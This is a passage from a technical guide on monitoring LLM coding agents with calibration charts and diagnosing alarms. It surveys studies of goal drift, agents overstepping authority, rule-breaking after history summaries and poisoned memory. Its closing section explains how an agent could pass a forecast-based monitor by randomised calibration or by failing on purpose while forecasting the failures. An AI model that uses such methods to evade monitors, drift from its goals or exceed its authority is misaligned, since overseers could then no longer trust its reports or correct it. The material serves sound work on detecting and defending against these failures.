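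Few logs contain enough dated faults, so the operator also has to introduce some. One clean way is to run a task twice from the same saved state with one thing changed. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find which stored memory led an agent astray. It restores the agent to the moment before an action, rewrites one memory to remove any harmful instruction, and runs both versions to the end with the same tools, settings and random seed. It repeats each pair because agents vary from run to run even when nothing is changed. The operator of the coding agent could likewise run each task with and without a broken tool.

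*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested monitors on 100-turn conversations. In some, the questions became harder at fixed turns, and in others the difficulty never changed. The main monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change in some conversations came at turn 34. Another monitor never raised an alarm because of a programming error, so it would have recorded no false alarms either. The conversations meant to be healthy were also unhealthy when the models saw the full history, with accuracy falling from about 0.6 to 0.1 within some twenty turns, even on questions that stayed easy. Before interpreting a lack of alarms, the operator should confirm that the monitor can raise one on a record of the intended length, and that the stretch meant to be healthy is healthy.

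### Comparing monitors fairly

A monitor can catch every failure by raising the alarm constantly, so the operator should compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate. To do this, the operator sets each monitor's threshold to give that rate on healthy runs, then records how many failures it catches and how soon. A ranking score such as AUROC can't replace this test, because it averages over all thresholds and the operator will use only one.

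Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, report all of these measures. They trained a small network to read the record of an agent's steps and warn that the run was heading for failure. They set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it, and ignored alarms that came only at the last step. Their "lead" is the share of a failed run still to come when the alarm sounds, with missed failures counted as zero. These are the results for the version that looks three steps ahead:

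| Benchmark | Failures caught | False alarms | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 10% | 22% |

An older method, which looks for unusual mixes of actions, caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, a better result than PrefixGuard's with the same limit on false alarms. But its alarms came with only 4–8% of the run left, after most of the damage or expense had happened.

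On τ²-Bench, false alarms exceeded 10% in every version that Huang and colleagues trained, at every warning distance they tried. A threshold set on one sample of healthy runs should therefore be checked on another. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and Huang and colleagues note that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

Some published scores can't be compared with these. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88–0.94 on balanced data. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and the second share falls when failures are rare. If a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of good runs, 90% of its alarms are real when half the runs fail, but only about 8% are real when 1% of runs fail.

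A monitor should also have to beat a trivial rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on simulated customer-service work. A monitor that read the agent's internal states had an AUROC of 0.787, but counting the steps in each run scored 0.716, because failing runs tend to be longer. Another trivial rule, transcript length, scored 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, slightly worse than guessing. Another monitor, which compared the text of each run with successful runs, fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers changed only the model that played the customer.

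Tests can also measure whether alarms lead to better work. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to detect when coding agents were looping, stalling or skipping steps, then gave them advice, often from a stronger model. The share of problems solved rose by an average of 9.9 percentage points. On the harder of two benchmarks, however, giving advice every five steps without a monitor raised the share by 2 to 13 points, and the monitor added another 2 to 5.

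### Dubey's trial of a neighbouring design

The closest large trial of an error chart on language-model agents is Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). Its agents don't state predictions. A separate small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as the length of its output, any error flags and a numerical summary of the output's meaning. A CUSUM adds up the network's errors during the run. The trial therefore tests whether this network's prediction errors can reveal a failing agent, but not whether errors in the agent's own predictions can.

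Dubey collected 2,823 episodes from three agent frameworks, using three small local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main reported result is that the monitor detects 71% of failures when false alarms are limited to 5%, with an AUROC of 0.872. Later, the paper gives the same figures as results of a simulation that generated the measurements without a language model, and Dubey writes that no claim about deployment depends on that simulation. The results for each kind of failure are more informative than these overall figures.

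| Failure introduced | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Looping | 48–100%, depending on the dataset |
| Corrupted content | 27%, or 58% with extra measurements of the content |
| Slow goal drift | Missed by every monitor of step-by-step surprise |

You would expect this pattern from the measurements. An agent that repeats itself or switches subject produces unusual steps, but a step that copies a wrong but plausible number looks normal, and an agent that changes its goal slowly never produces a surprising step. The result for sudden changes is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about gradual goal drift.

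The baseline didn't transfer between models. When Dubey applied a baseline from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and the false-alarm rate was 75%. Refitting the baseline on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so Llama could be monitored with a baseline of its own. Şenol had a similar result with a CUSUM that tracked correct answers. He developed a version on GPT-4o-mini and froze it, and it then caught 6 of 18 scheduled changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B.

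The monitor did worst on failures that arose naturally. Dubey ran 30 episodes without introducing any faults, at a setting that makes a model's output more random, and 11 failed. In seven the agent stopped early without saying so, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so the failures tended to look more normal than the successes. Even with a baseline from the same setting, the monitor gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Dubey ran 55 more episodes to look for made-up results, but only two occurred, so he drew no conclusion from them.

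The trial also included AFTraj-2K, a collection of multi-agent runs from *AgentForesight* (2026) in which several AI judges had verified where the decisive error occurred. Dubey's monitor ranked these runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at the chosen threshold it detected only 4.8% of the failures. Flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught slightly more, so the AUROC alone would have been a misleading guide to the monitor's usefulness at that threshold.

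Simple checks of the results did better than the monitor on the same episodes. One recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in that set, so a fairer test is their performance on 120 new episodes, where they caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. These checks only work when someone can specify the task's correct steps. In those cases, an operator should use them first, and can also score the agent's forecasts against their results.

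### Why introduced failures are easier to catch

The person who designs a fault usually knows what the monitor measures and tends to choose a fault that affects that measurement. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a monitor flagged all seven agents with introduced drift and none of the ten healthy ones. The drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit, so a mediocre monitor would have caught them too.

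Results also tend to be worse on real data. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting drift on 100 invented prompts and 0.83 on real coding sessions. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because Wang improved the detector in four stages while measuring it on the invented prompts.

Simulating other parts of the system can also give misleading results. Dubey tested a scheme in which the monitor decides when to call an AI judge that uses more compute. Assuming the judge caught 90% of failures, the scheme kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have given. Dubey then measured a real judge, which caught 55% of failures, and with that figure in the simulation the scheme kept only 43%.

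Introduced faults also have a clear starting point, which suits a chart designed to find the moment of change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 recorded failures of multi-agent systems and found that errors entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. This left little healthy behaviour to compare with what followed. Many failures may have no decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent had given up while it could still have reached the goal.

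Short episodes are also a problem for any method that accumulates evidence. The coding agent's CUSUM, starting from zero, reaches its threshold only after 16 failures in a row. A chart that accumulates evidence at a similar rate within a run could not raise an alarm if the run ended five steps after the fault. In Dubey's trial, the monitor outscored one without memory by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when at most three steps followed the fault, and by 0.40 when at least nine did. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) adds that the informative steps are usually few and often come late.

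Stated predictions give one error per task, so their chart accumulates evidence across tasks and the length of each task matters less. But the chart can still miss a change if the agent does too few tasks after it. If the operator replaces the coding agent every 50 tasks and starts a new chart each time, the chart will usually miss halved odds, which take about 105 tasks to detect.

### A test plan for stated predictions

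The following plan is for the coding agent's CUSUM for halved odds, with a threshold of 6.8. The figures are approximate and assume independent tasks. The operator should write down the pass marks before starting.

**False alarms.** The chart should average 21,000 healthy tasks between false alarms. A chart with exactly that average has a 5% chance of raising no alarm in 63,000 healthy tasks, so confirming the figure directly would take that many tasks without an alarm, or more than three years of work. Testing the chart at a lower threshold is more practical. At about 3.8, it should raise a false alarm roughly every 1,000 tasks, so 3,000 healthy tasks should produce about three, and seven or more would count as failure. A chart with three times the expected rate of false alarms would fail this test about 79% of the time. The operator still has to extrapolate from 3.8 to the working threshold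 of 6.8, which is risky if failures cluster.

The operator makes 20 test records for each change to be introduced. Each record starts with a healthy stretch, followed by at least 250 tasks with the change at full strength.

| Change | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A broken tool or weaker model lowers success to 54% | About 97% of records give an alarm within 250 tasks | 3 or more misses |
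| The same fall, spread evenly over 20 days | At least as many give an alarm by 250 tasks after the fall is complete | 3 or more misses |
| The share of hard tasks rises from 50% to 82%, with the same agent | Almost no alarms | 2 or more alarms |
| New instructions divert 23% of tasks, which then fail | Same as the broken tool, since success falls to 54% | 3 or more misses |
| New instructions add an unauthorised action, but the tests still pass | No change in the errors | None; record it as a blind spot |

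If the chart works as calculated, it has only about a 3% chance of missing three or more of the 20 broken-tool records. The gradual version will take longer to detect, because the running sum doesn't tend to rise until success drops below 62%, about ten days in. For the last change, the test should confirm that the separate count of unauthorised actions rises.

Testing with changes of several sizes shows how small a change the monitor can detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests a different kind of monitor this way, using live services as well as fine-tuned and pruned models with large and small modifications. For the coding agent, the operator could add a fault that lowers success only to 65%. The chart takes 25 days on average to detect that, so the operator would not expect it to detect the fault within 250 tasks.

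If all the tasks are fresh, testing each change takes at least 5,000 tasks after the change begins. Another method takes fewer runs: run the agent on the same 1,000 tasks with and without the fault, then build the 20 records by drawing whole days from the two sets. Comparing about 700 tasks in each condition would measure the fall in success rate to within five percentage points, which is worth doing because a broken tool may matter less than expected. Records built this way share tasks, so they are less informative than 20 fresh ones, and testers should check the result on a few fresh records.

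Şenol gives a formula for the smallest fall that a single batch can reveal. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

smallest fall = (1.645 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change. For the coding agent, a batch of 20 tasks can reveal only falls of about 26 points or more, and detecting a fall of 16 points takes about 53 tasks. Pooling helps if the same change affects several agents. In Şenol's simulations, one 100-turn conversation reliably revealed only falls of about 50 points or more, but pooling six conversations lowered this threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

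A monitor that makes no errors on a small test may still have a high error rate. If it misses none of n failure records, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence, which is 14% for 20 records. Şenol applies the same formula to false alarms and points out that two healthy records without an alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate of 78%.

As a baseline, the operator should run a chart of the plain success rate on the same records, with its threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate as the error chart. Both charts should catch the broken tool. When the share of hard tasks rises, the success chart should raise an alarm after about 105 tasks, but the error chart should not, because the agent's forecasts will have fallen along with its success rate. If the error chart also raises an alarm, the forecasts have added nothing to counting successes, and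 the operator can stop asking for them.

Finally, the operator repeats the test on a second model, with a new baseline but the same rules for choosing thresholds. If the chart works there only after someone adjusts those rules, the first result applies only to the first model.

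## Working out what an alarm means

The chart uses two numbers for each task, a stated probability and a recorded outcome. Different causes can produce the same numbers, and therefore the same alarm, so the chart alone can't distinguish them. The agent may have changed how it forecasts or how it does the tasks, or the agent may be unchanged and a grader may be recording the results differently.

Some alarms go off when nothing has changed. Even when the change is real, the tasks that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate its size, because charts usually cross their limits during a spell of bad luck. The operator should therefore measure the change on tasks done after the alarm. If the coding agent is healthy, its success rate over the next 200 tasks has about a 95% chance of being within six percentage points of 70%.

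### A second forecaster

A second set of forecasts helps narrow down the cause of an alarm. An outside forecaster, which shares neither the agent's model nor its memory, predicts whether the agent will succeed at the same tasks. It can be a simple list of baseline success rates by type of task, or a different language model that reads each task. The operator corrects its forecasts against the baseline and then freezes the forecaster. If the forecaster is a language model, a saved copy of an open-weight model is safest, because, as *Recursive Governance* points out, a provider can replace the model behind a service without the customer doing anything.

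The outside forecaster estimates how the healthy agent would have done on today's tasks. If the tasks get harder, a good forecaster lowers its forecasts, and its average error stays near zero. If the agent gets worse at the same tasks, the forecasts stay at 0.70 and the average error is −0.16.

Blandfort and Pawar used a similar comparison. After they trained models to predict their own behaviour, the models' self-reports on a test of discrimination became more accurate. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor, because the training had made each model's behaviour more typical. They subtracted this second improvement from the first and credited only the remainder to the self-reports. Their earlier finding that models have little special knowledge of their own conduct also suggests that an outsider need not be at much disadvantage.

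If the agent states p and the outside forecaster states f, the difference between their errors is

(y − f) − (y − p) = p − f

The outcome y cancels in the difference between the two errors, leaving p − f, the disagreement between the two forecasters. The operator can track this disagreement before any outcome arrives, and a faulty grader can't affect it. If p − f changes, either the agent's forecasts have moved for a reason that the outside forecaster doesn't detect in the tasks, or the outside forecaster has detected a change in the tasks that the agent's forecasts don't reflect. If both sets of errors turn negative while p − f stays the same, the cause affected the work or the grading without affecting either forecast.

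### A table of signatures

The table shows what each cause would do to the coding agent, with the sizes chosen to make the rows comparable. It assumes the outside forecaster can recognise harder tasks. Each error is an average of outcome minus forecast.

| Cause | Agent's errors | Average stated probability | Recorded success rate | Outside forecaster's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
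| Harder tasks, forecasts adjust | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Harder tasks, forecasts don't adjust | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Lost ability, forecasts don't adjust | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Lost ability, forecasts adjust | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Stricter grader | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Model update that only raises confidence | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Goal drift, forecasts assume the assigned goal | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
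| Goal drift, forecasts allow for the new goal | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Goal drift, assigned task still succeeds | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Misreporting, inflated forecasts | −0.16 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Misreporting, deliberate failures forecast in advance | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

Unnoticed loss of ability, a stricter grader and one form of goal drift have identical rows (−0.16, 0.70, 0.54 and −0.16), so no analysis of these four averages can separate them. Goal drift that leaves the assigned task intact has the same row as perfect health.

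A model update can also change ability or goals, and the measures will then match one of the other rows. Timing is often the best clue to an update, because all the measures it affects change on the same day. If the outside forecaster doesn't detect that the new tasks are harder, the agent will appear to have lost ability.

### The silent case

Suppose bad notes in the coding agent's memory reduce its success rate to 0.54. The forecasting copy of the model can read the same notes, so its forecasts also fall to 0.54 and the errors average zero again.

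The calibration CUSUM now compares each forecast of 0.54 with 0.37, the probability of success if the odds were halved. A success adds −0.38 to the sum and a failure adds +0.31, so the sum drifts down by about 0.060 per task, compared with 0.054 when the agent was healthy. The chart therefore looks slightly healthier than before, although the agent is doing much worse.

A chart that compares successes with a fixed rate of 0.70 would raise an alarm after about 105 tasks. The average forecast can show the change sooner. If individual forecasts vary as much as those of the agent that states 0.95 and 0.45, chance moves a day's average forecast by about 0.035 and a day's success rate by about 0.065. A fall of 0.16 in the average forecast would therefore be noticeable on the first day, before the operator knows any outcomes.

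The forecasts in this case are honest and still useful for deciding which work to check. But the calibration chart can stay flat while the agent's performance declines seriously, so the operator needs to plot all four columns of the table. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts its failures would produce the same flat chart (discussed in "Agents that try to pass the monitor").

### When goal drift raises the errors

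An agent can predict its actions perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal. A coding agent that reorganises the test suite instead of fixing the login bug may still correctly predict every file it will change. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) measure how strongly each message depends on the one before, and they similarly note in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that a system can score as coherent while doing the wrong task.

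Suppose the agent diverts a share d of its tasks to another goal and still achieves the assigned result on a share s of those. If its forecasts stay at 0.70, its average error is

d × (s − 0.70)

If the agent diverts 23% of its tasks and all of them fail, the error is −0.16. If the diverted tasks succeed half as often as normal, their success rate s is 0.35 and the error is −0.08. The error is zero if they succeed as often as normal, however many the agent diverts, or if the forecasts allow for the diversion.

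Goal drift raises prediction errors when the forecast assumes the assigned goal but the agent pursues another and does worse on the assigned one. Asking a separate copy of the model for the forecast may help if the drift comes from something in the acting agent's history, because a copy that sees only the task will probably still assume the assigned goal. The copy may share the drift if a model update caused it.

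### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, while news articles and emails pushed for the other without ordering a change. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget in suitable investments fell compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The team ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

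With a plain statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful statement nearly eliminated this drift. Even with that statement, agents drifted when they had to pursue profits for a while and then switch to minimising emissions. They drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, mostly by failing to sell their old shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps.

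The researchers asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the switching runs. Agents that had drifted further were more likely to state a shifted goal. If their forecasts had shifted in the same way, prediction errors might have stayed flat. But a goal stated after the run is weak evidence of what an agent would have forecast before each trade.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Prediction errors would be most likely to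 rise in this last case, because an agent that knows its goal may expect to achieve it.

A coding agent can also drift without its test results changing. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout, with ten runs per setting. In one setting, the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, while the code contained comments in favour of the checks. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero to 100% by the ninth request. An agent can break such a rule and still write code that works, so a forecast of whether the code will pass its tests could remain accurate.

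Accurate forecasts can hide a problem. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each designed with a slow permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs. Had it forecast a 92% chance of success every time, it would have been calibrated despite these violations. The shortcut was usually unnecessary, since 86% of tasks had at least one successful run without a violation across eight models. The benchmark is a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

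Sometimes an agent that seems to have a new goal has lost an instruction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied software that summarises an agent's history to save space. Seven models never broke a rule while they could see it in full, but after a summary they broke it in 30% of episodes. To isolate the cause, Chen tested one model, GLM-5.1, with a summary that left out the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the violations stopped.

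An agent can depart from its plan and still pursue its goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviewed samples of agents' work on long game-building projects. On the largest projects, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell to 91% in the last quarter, but every sampled action still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was typically in scope that had been approved after the original plan. Arjmandi measures goal drift as departure from a plan, so such work could be counted as drift.

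None of these experiments required agents to forecast their success before acting, so the results can't show whether goal drift raises prediction errors. Arjmandi's agent did log predictions, but the system used them to test its beliefs about the game. There is also no agreed test for drift to compare the errors with, since *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a general criterion. Another difficulty is that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

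### An order for the diagnosis

It helps to rule out ordinary faults before blaming the agent's goals. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) did this for a simulated asset management firm, where an agent emailed clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. He sorted every breach into bad data, faulty execution or drift before calculating any drift scores. Even without pressure, about 10% of recipients were people whose eligibility the firm couldn't prove because duplicate records contradicted each other, and counting those cases as drift would have wrongly blamed the agent.

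For the coding agent, a sensible order is as follows.

1. **Check the grader and the tools.** Run the current grader on stored work from the baseline. That work hasn't changed, so a different pass rate points to the grader. Then check the tools' error logs and the record of recent changes. Arjmandi had to discard four of the first eight runs of his system because its own checks failed. A separate bug credited 96 clicks in one run to the wrong objects, which made the agent appear to drift.

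2. **Rerun a fixed set of reference tasks.** These tasks can't have become harder, so a fall in success points to the agent or its tools. If the old model is still available, running it with the current tools shows whether the model is responsible. New sessions may miss a problem that has built up in the agent's history, so the operator should also run the tasks in copies of its live session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used such copies to put fixed questions to coding agents without disturbing their work. They compared the answers with those given after filler text of the same length. They were measuring changes in the assistant's manner, but the same procedure works for reference tasks.

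3. **Compare results by type of task.** If only the mix has changed, the success rate within each type should be the same as before. A fall in one type suggests where to look. Testing many types separately makes a false alarm more likely, so the operator needs a stricter test or fresh data.

4. **Ask the outside forecaster.** A label such as "bug fix" can cover tasks that have become much harder. If the outside forecasts have fallen with the success rate, harder tasks are the likely explanation.

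5. **Read the transcripts.** Mix runs from before and after the change, remove the dates, and include successes as well as failures. The reader should look at what the agent tried to do as well as what it finished. In Voroshilov's test with six messages from the manager, the agent searched beyond the permitted clients in all 15 runs but contacted ineligible people in only four. With the limits left out of its instructions, it contacted them in 13.

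Even if the transcripts suggest a plausible explanation, the operator should test it by removing the suspected cause and running the tasks again. Pan and colleagues illustrate why with an airline-booking agent that retrieves two memories, one that looks suspicious but is harmless and one that looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second prevents the theft.

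### One alarm from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. The coding agent's calibration chart raises an alarm. Over the next 200 tasks, the average forecast is 0.70, but only 108 (54%) succeed. The agent's errors therefore average −0.16, which fits several rows of the table.

The operator first reruns the grader on 200 stored results from the baseline. It passes 139, compared with 140 originally, so it hasn't become stricter. The tools' error rates look normal. The change log has two recent entries: a new version of the code-search tool, and a lower limit on how much history the agent keeps before the software summarises it.

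In new sessions, the agent completes 138 of 200 reference tasks, close to its usual 140, so the model and the new search tool seem to work. In copies of the live session, it completes only 110, so something in the session's history is probably causing the failures.

Next, the operator divides the 200 live tasks by type. Half are bug fixes and half are new features, as in the baseline, where the agent completed 70% of each. It has now completed 71 of 100 bug fixes but only 37 of 100 features. The outside forecaster gave the features an average 0.69 chance of success, so they don't appear to be harder than before.

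The operator gives a colleague 40 failed feature runs to read, 20 from before the change and 20 from after, shuffled and without dates. In 16 of the later runs and one of the earlier ones, the agent spent most of its time making existing code faster and left the feature unfinished. The previous week, someone had asked the agent to spend a day on speed improvements. The session summary included that request but omitted the message that ended the speed work.

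To test this explanation, the operator restores the missing message in copies of the live session. Successes on the 100 reference features rise from 40 to 68. The agent had been pursuing an old goal because of a faulty summary. The operator fixes the live session, has the software reinsert current instructions after every summary, and leaves the baseline unchanged. Reinserting instructions this way eliminated violations in Chen's main tests.

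The alarm depended on how the operator collected the forecasts. The forecasting copy received each new task without the session's summary, so it predicted that the agent would work on the feature. If it had also received the summary, it might have predicted the failures, and the calibration chart would have stayed flat.

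## Agents that try to pass the monitor

An agent may choose its forecasts or its actions to avoid setting off an alarm. Economists and statisticians have long studied the forecasting part of this problem by asking whether a test can tell an expert from a charlatan who knows nothing about the subject but wants to pass. A test that uses only forecasts and outcomes usually can't. An agent has an advantage over these charlatans because it carries out the tasks whose outcomes it predicts, so it can influence those outcomes.

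### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, but only by randomising. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, it could rain whenever the rule gave rain less than a 50% chance and stay dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points. A forecaster who draws each forecast at random can stay calibrated even if the weather depends on everything that happened up to yesterday, as long as it doesn't depend on today's draw.

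The result took seven years to get from technical report to journal. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected it without review, saying it "cannot be true". Hart's short proof shows that after N³ forecasts, the forecaster can hold the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and frequencies, to 1/N. An agent with 50 tasks a day could guarantee an error of at most ten points after 1,000 tasks, or 20 days, and five points after 8,000 tasks, or 160 days. These figures hold even for the most hostile sequence of outcomes. On ordinary work, an agent could be calibrated much sooner by stating its usual success rate every time.

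### Why randomising works

Hart's proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. A very small game shows the idea. There is one task, and the forecaster must state either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of success. The test works like this:

| Forecast | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | Pass | Fail |
| One-third | Fail | Pass |

A forecaster who knew the true chance of success would choose the forecast on the more likely side and pass at least half the time. The minimax theorem gives the same guarantee to a forecaster who doesn't know that chance. In a finite game, if a player has a good enough reply to every strategy the opponent could announce, the player also has one randomised strategy that does as well with no announcement. Here, that strategy is to choose between the two forecasts by tossing a fair coin, which passes half the time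 whether the task succeeds or fails. A forecaster who always made the same choice could fail every time.

The argument for calibration uses the same game, played over many days. If the forecaster knew the rule that generates the weather, including any chance in it, it could announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true probability would lie between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck would add at most about five points of error, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the error within ten points against any rule it knows. By the minimax theorem, it also has a single randomised strategy that works against every rule, without knowing which one it faces.

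### From calibration to other tests

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result well beyond calibration. Suppose a test uses only forecasts and outcomes and ends after a fixed number of tasks. Suppose also that, whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who knows the process and reports its true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy passes at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the process.

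Making the test longer doesn't help, because Shmaya (2008) proved a similar result for essentially every test of forecasts and outcomes that anyone could write down, including tests that require infinitely many outcomes. Choosing the test at random doesn't help either. Foster and Vohra point out in their 2011 survey, *Calibration*, that a random mixture of good tests is itself a good test, so a charlatan who knows the probabilities used to choose the test can pass it too.

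These theorems prove that a strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it. The survey describes a quick test that a charlatan could pass only by factoring large numbers, and nobody expects an efficient method for doing that. A calibration chart has no such protection, because some known procedures for staying calibrated are very simple.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't restore the test either. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a procedure that guarantees calibration under the Brier score also guarantees it under every bounded proper score. But the paper also shows that anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts will, in the long run, have no systematic reason to regret it, even if the forecaster was a charlatan. For example, someone who checks all work forecast at 45% could not have done better with a different fixed rule for those tasks.

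Calibration is therefore worth having, but a flat calibration chart doesn't show that the agent knows anything about its tasks. Better evidence of knowledge is discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate the tasks the agent completes from those it fails. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score because it reflects both. They also show how to repair calibration as the forecasts come in, without harming discrimination. Each time the agent states 85%, the operator replaces that forecast with the agent's success rate on earlier tasks where it stated 85%. If that rate is steady at 70%, the replacement eventually lowers the Brier score on those tasks by 0.15², or about 0.02. The operator can do this without knowing anything about the tasks, so good calibration is weak evidence of expertise.

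### Ways out, and what they cost

Each way around these results drops one of their assumptions.

**Requiring the whole theory in advance.** In the theorems, the tester sees only the forecasts made along the history that actually occurred. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) found that a test immune to charlatans has to use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructed such a test. The expert must first state a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including those that never happen. For 50 tasks with two possible outcomes each, there are about 10¹⁵ complete histories.

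A person can't write all that down, but a saved copy of the agent's forecasting model is close to a theory of this kind, because the operator can get a forecast from it after any invented history. The guarantee is weak, though. Whatever strategy a charlatan uses, the test would expose it on many sequences, but "many" is meant in a topological sense, and those sequences may be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test is likely to reject a charlatan. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) also shows that without restrictions on the permitted theories, no test is certain to discredit a strategic expert by a given deadline. An operator can use invented histories to find strange forecasting habits, but can't base a guarantee on them.

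**One way to catch a charlatan is to restrict what might be true.** Suppose everyone knows that an agent succeeds on some set of tasks at a fixed rate of either 30% or 70%, and the forecaster must name the rate beforehand. A charlatan, who doesn't know the rate, can only guess. After 100 tasks the operator will almost certainly know it, so the charlatan fails half the time. However, the restriction has to be severe. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) covers processes in which every order of the outcomes is equally likely, which amounts to a fixed success rate drawn at random from some distribution. Even under this strong assumption, a charlatan can still pass when the data are finite. The paper gives a test that works, but it needs infinitely many outcomes.

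An operator can get around this by using reference tasks whose success rates are already known from the baseline, information the tester in the theorems doesn't have. On the earlier even mix of easy and hard tasks, an informed forecaster's Brier score should be about 0.15, compared with 0.21 for one that always states 0.70. The method is practical as long as the agent can't recognise the reference tasks and hasn't learned their success rates.

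**Comparing forecasters.** *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts is informed, a simple test can identify the informed one in a fixed time and without invented histories. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) adds that the two experts' forecasts may instead turn out to be close, in which case the choice matters little. Both papers use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, in the long run, the test based on this ratio is essentially the only one that treats the experts alike, never picks the wrong expert when the other is fully informed, and meets a basic standard of reasonableness. However, their test may pick neither expert.

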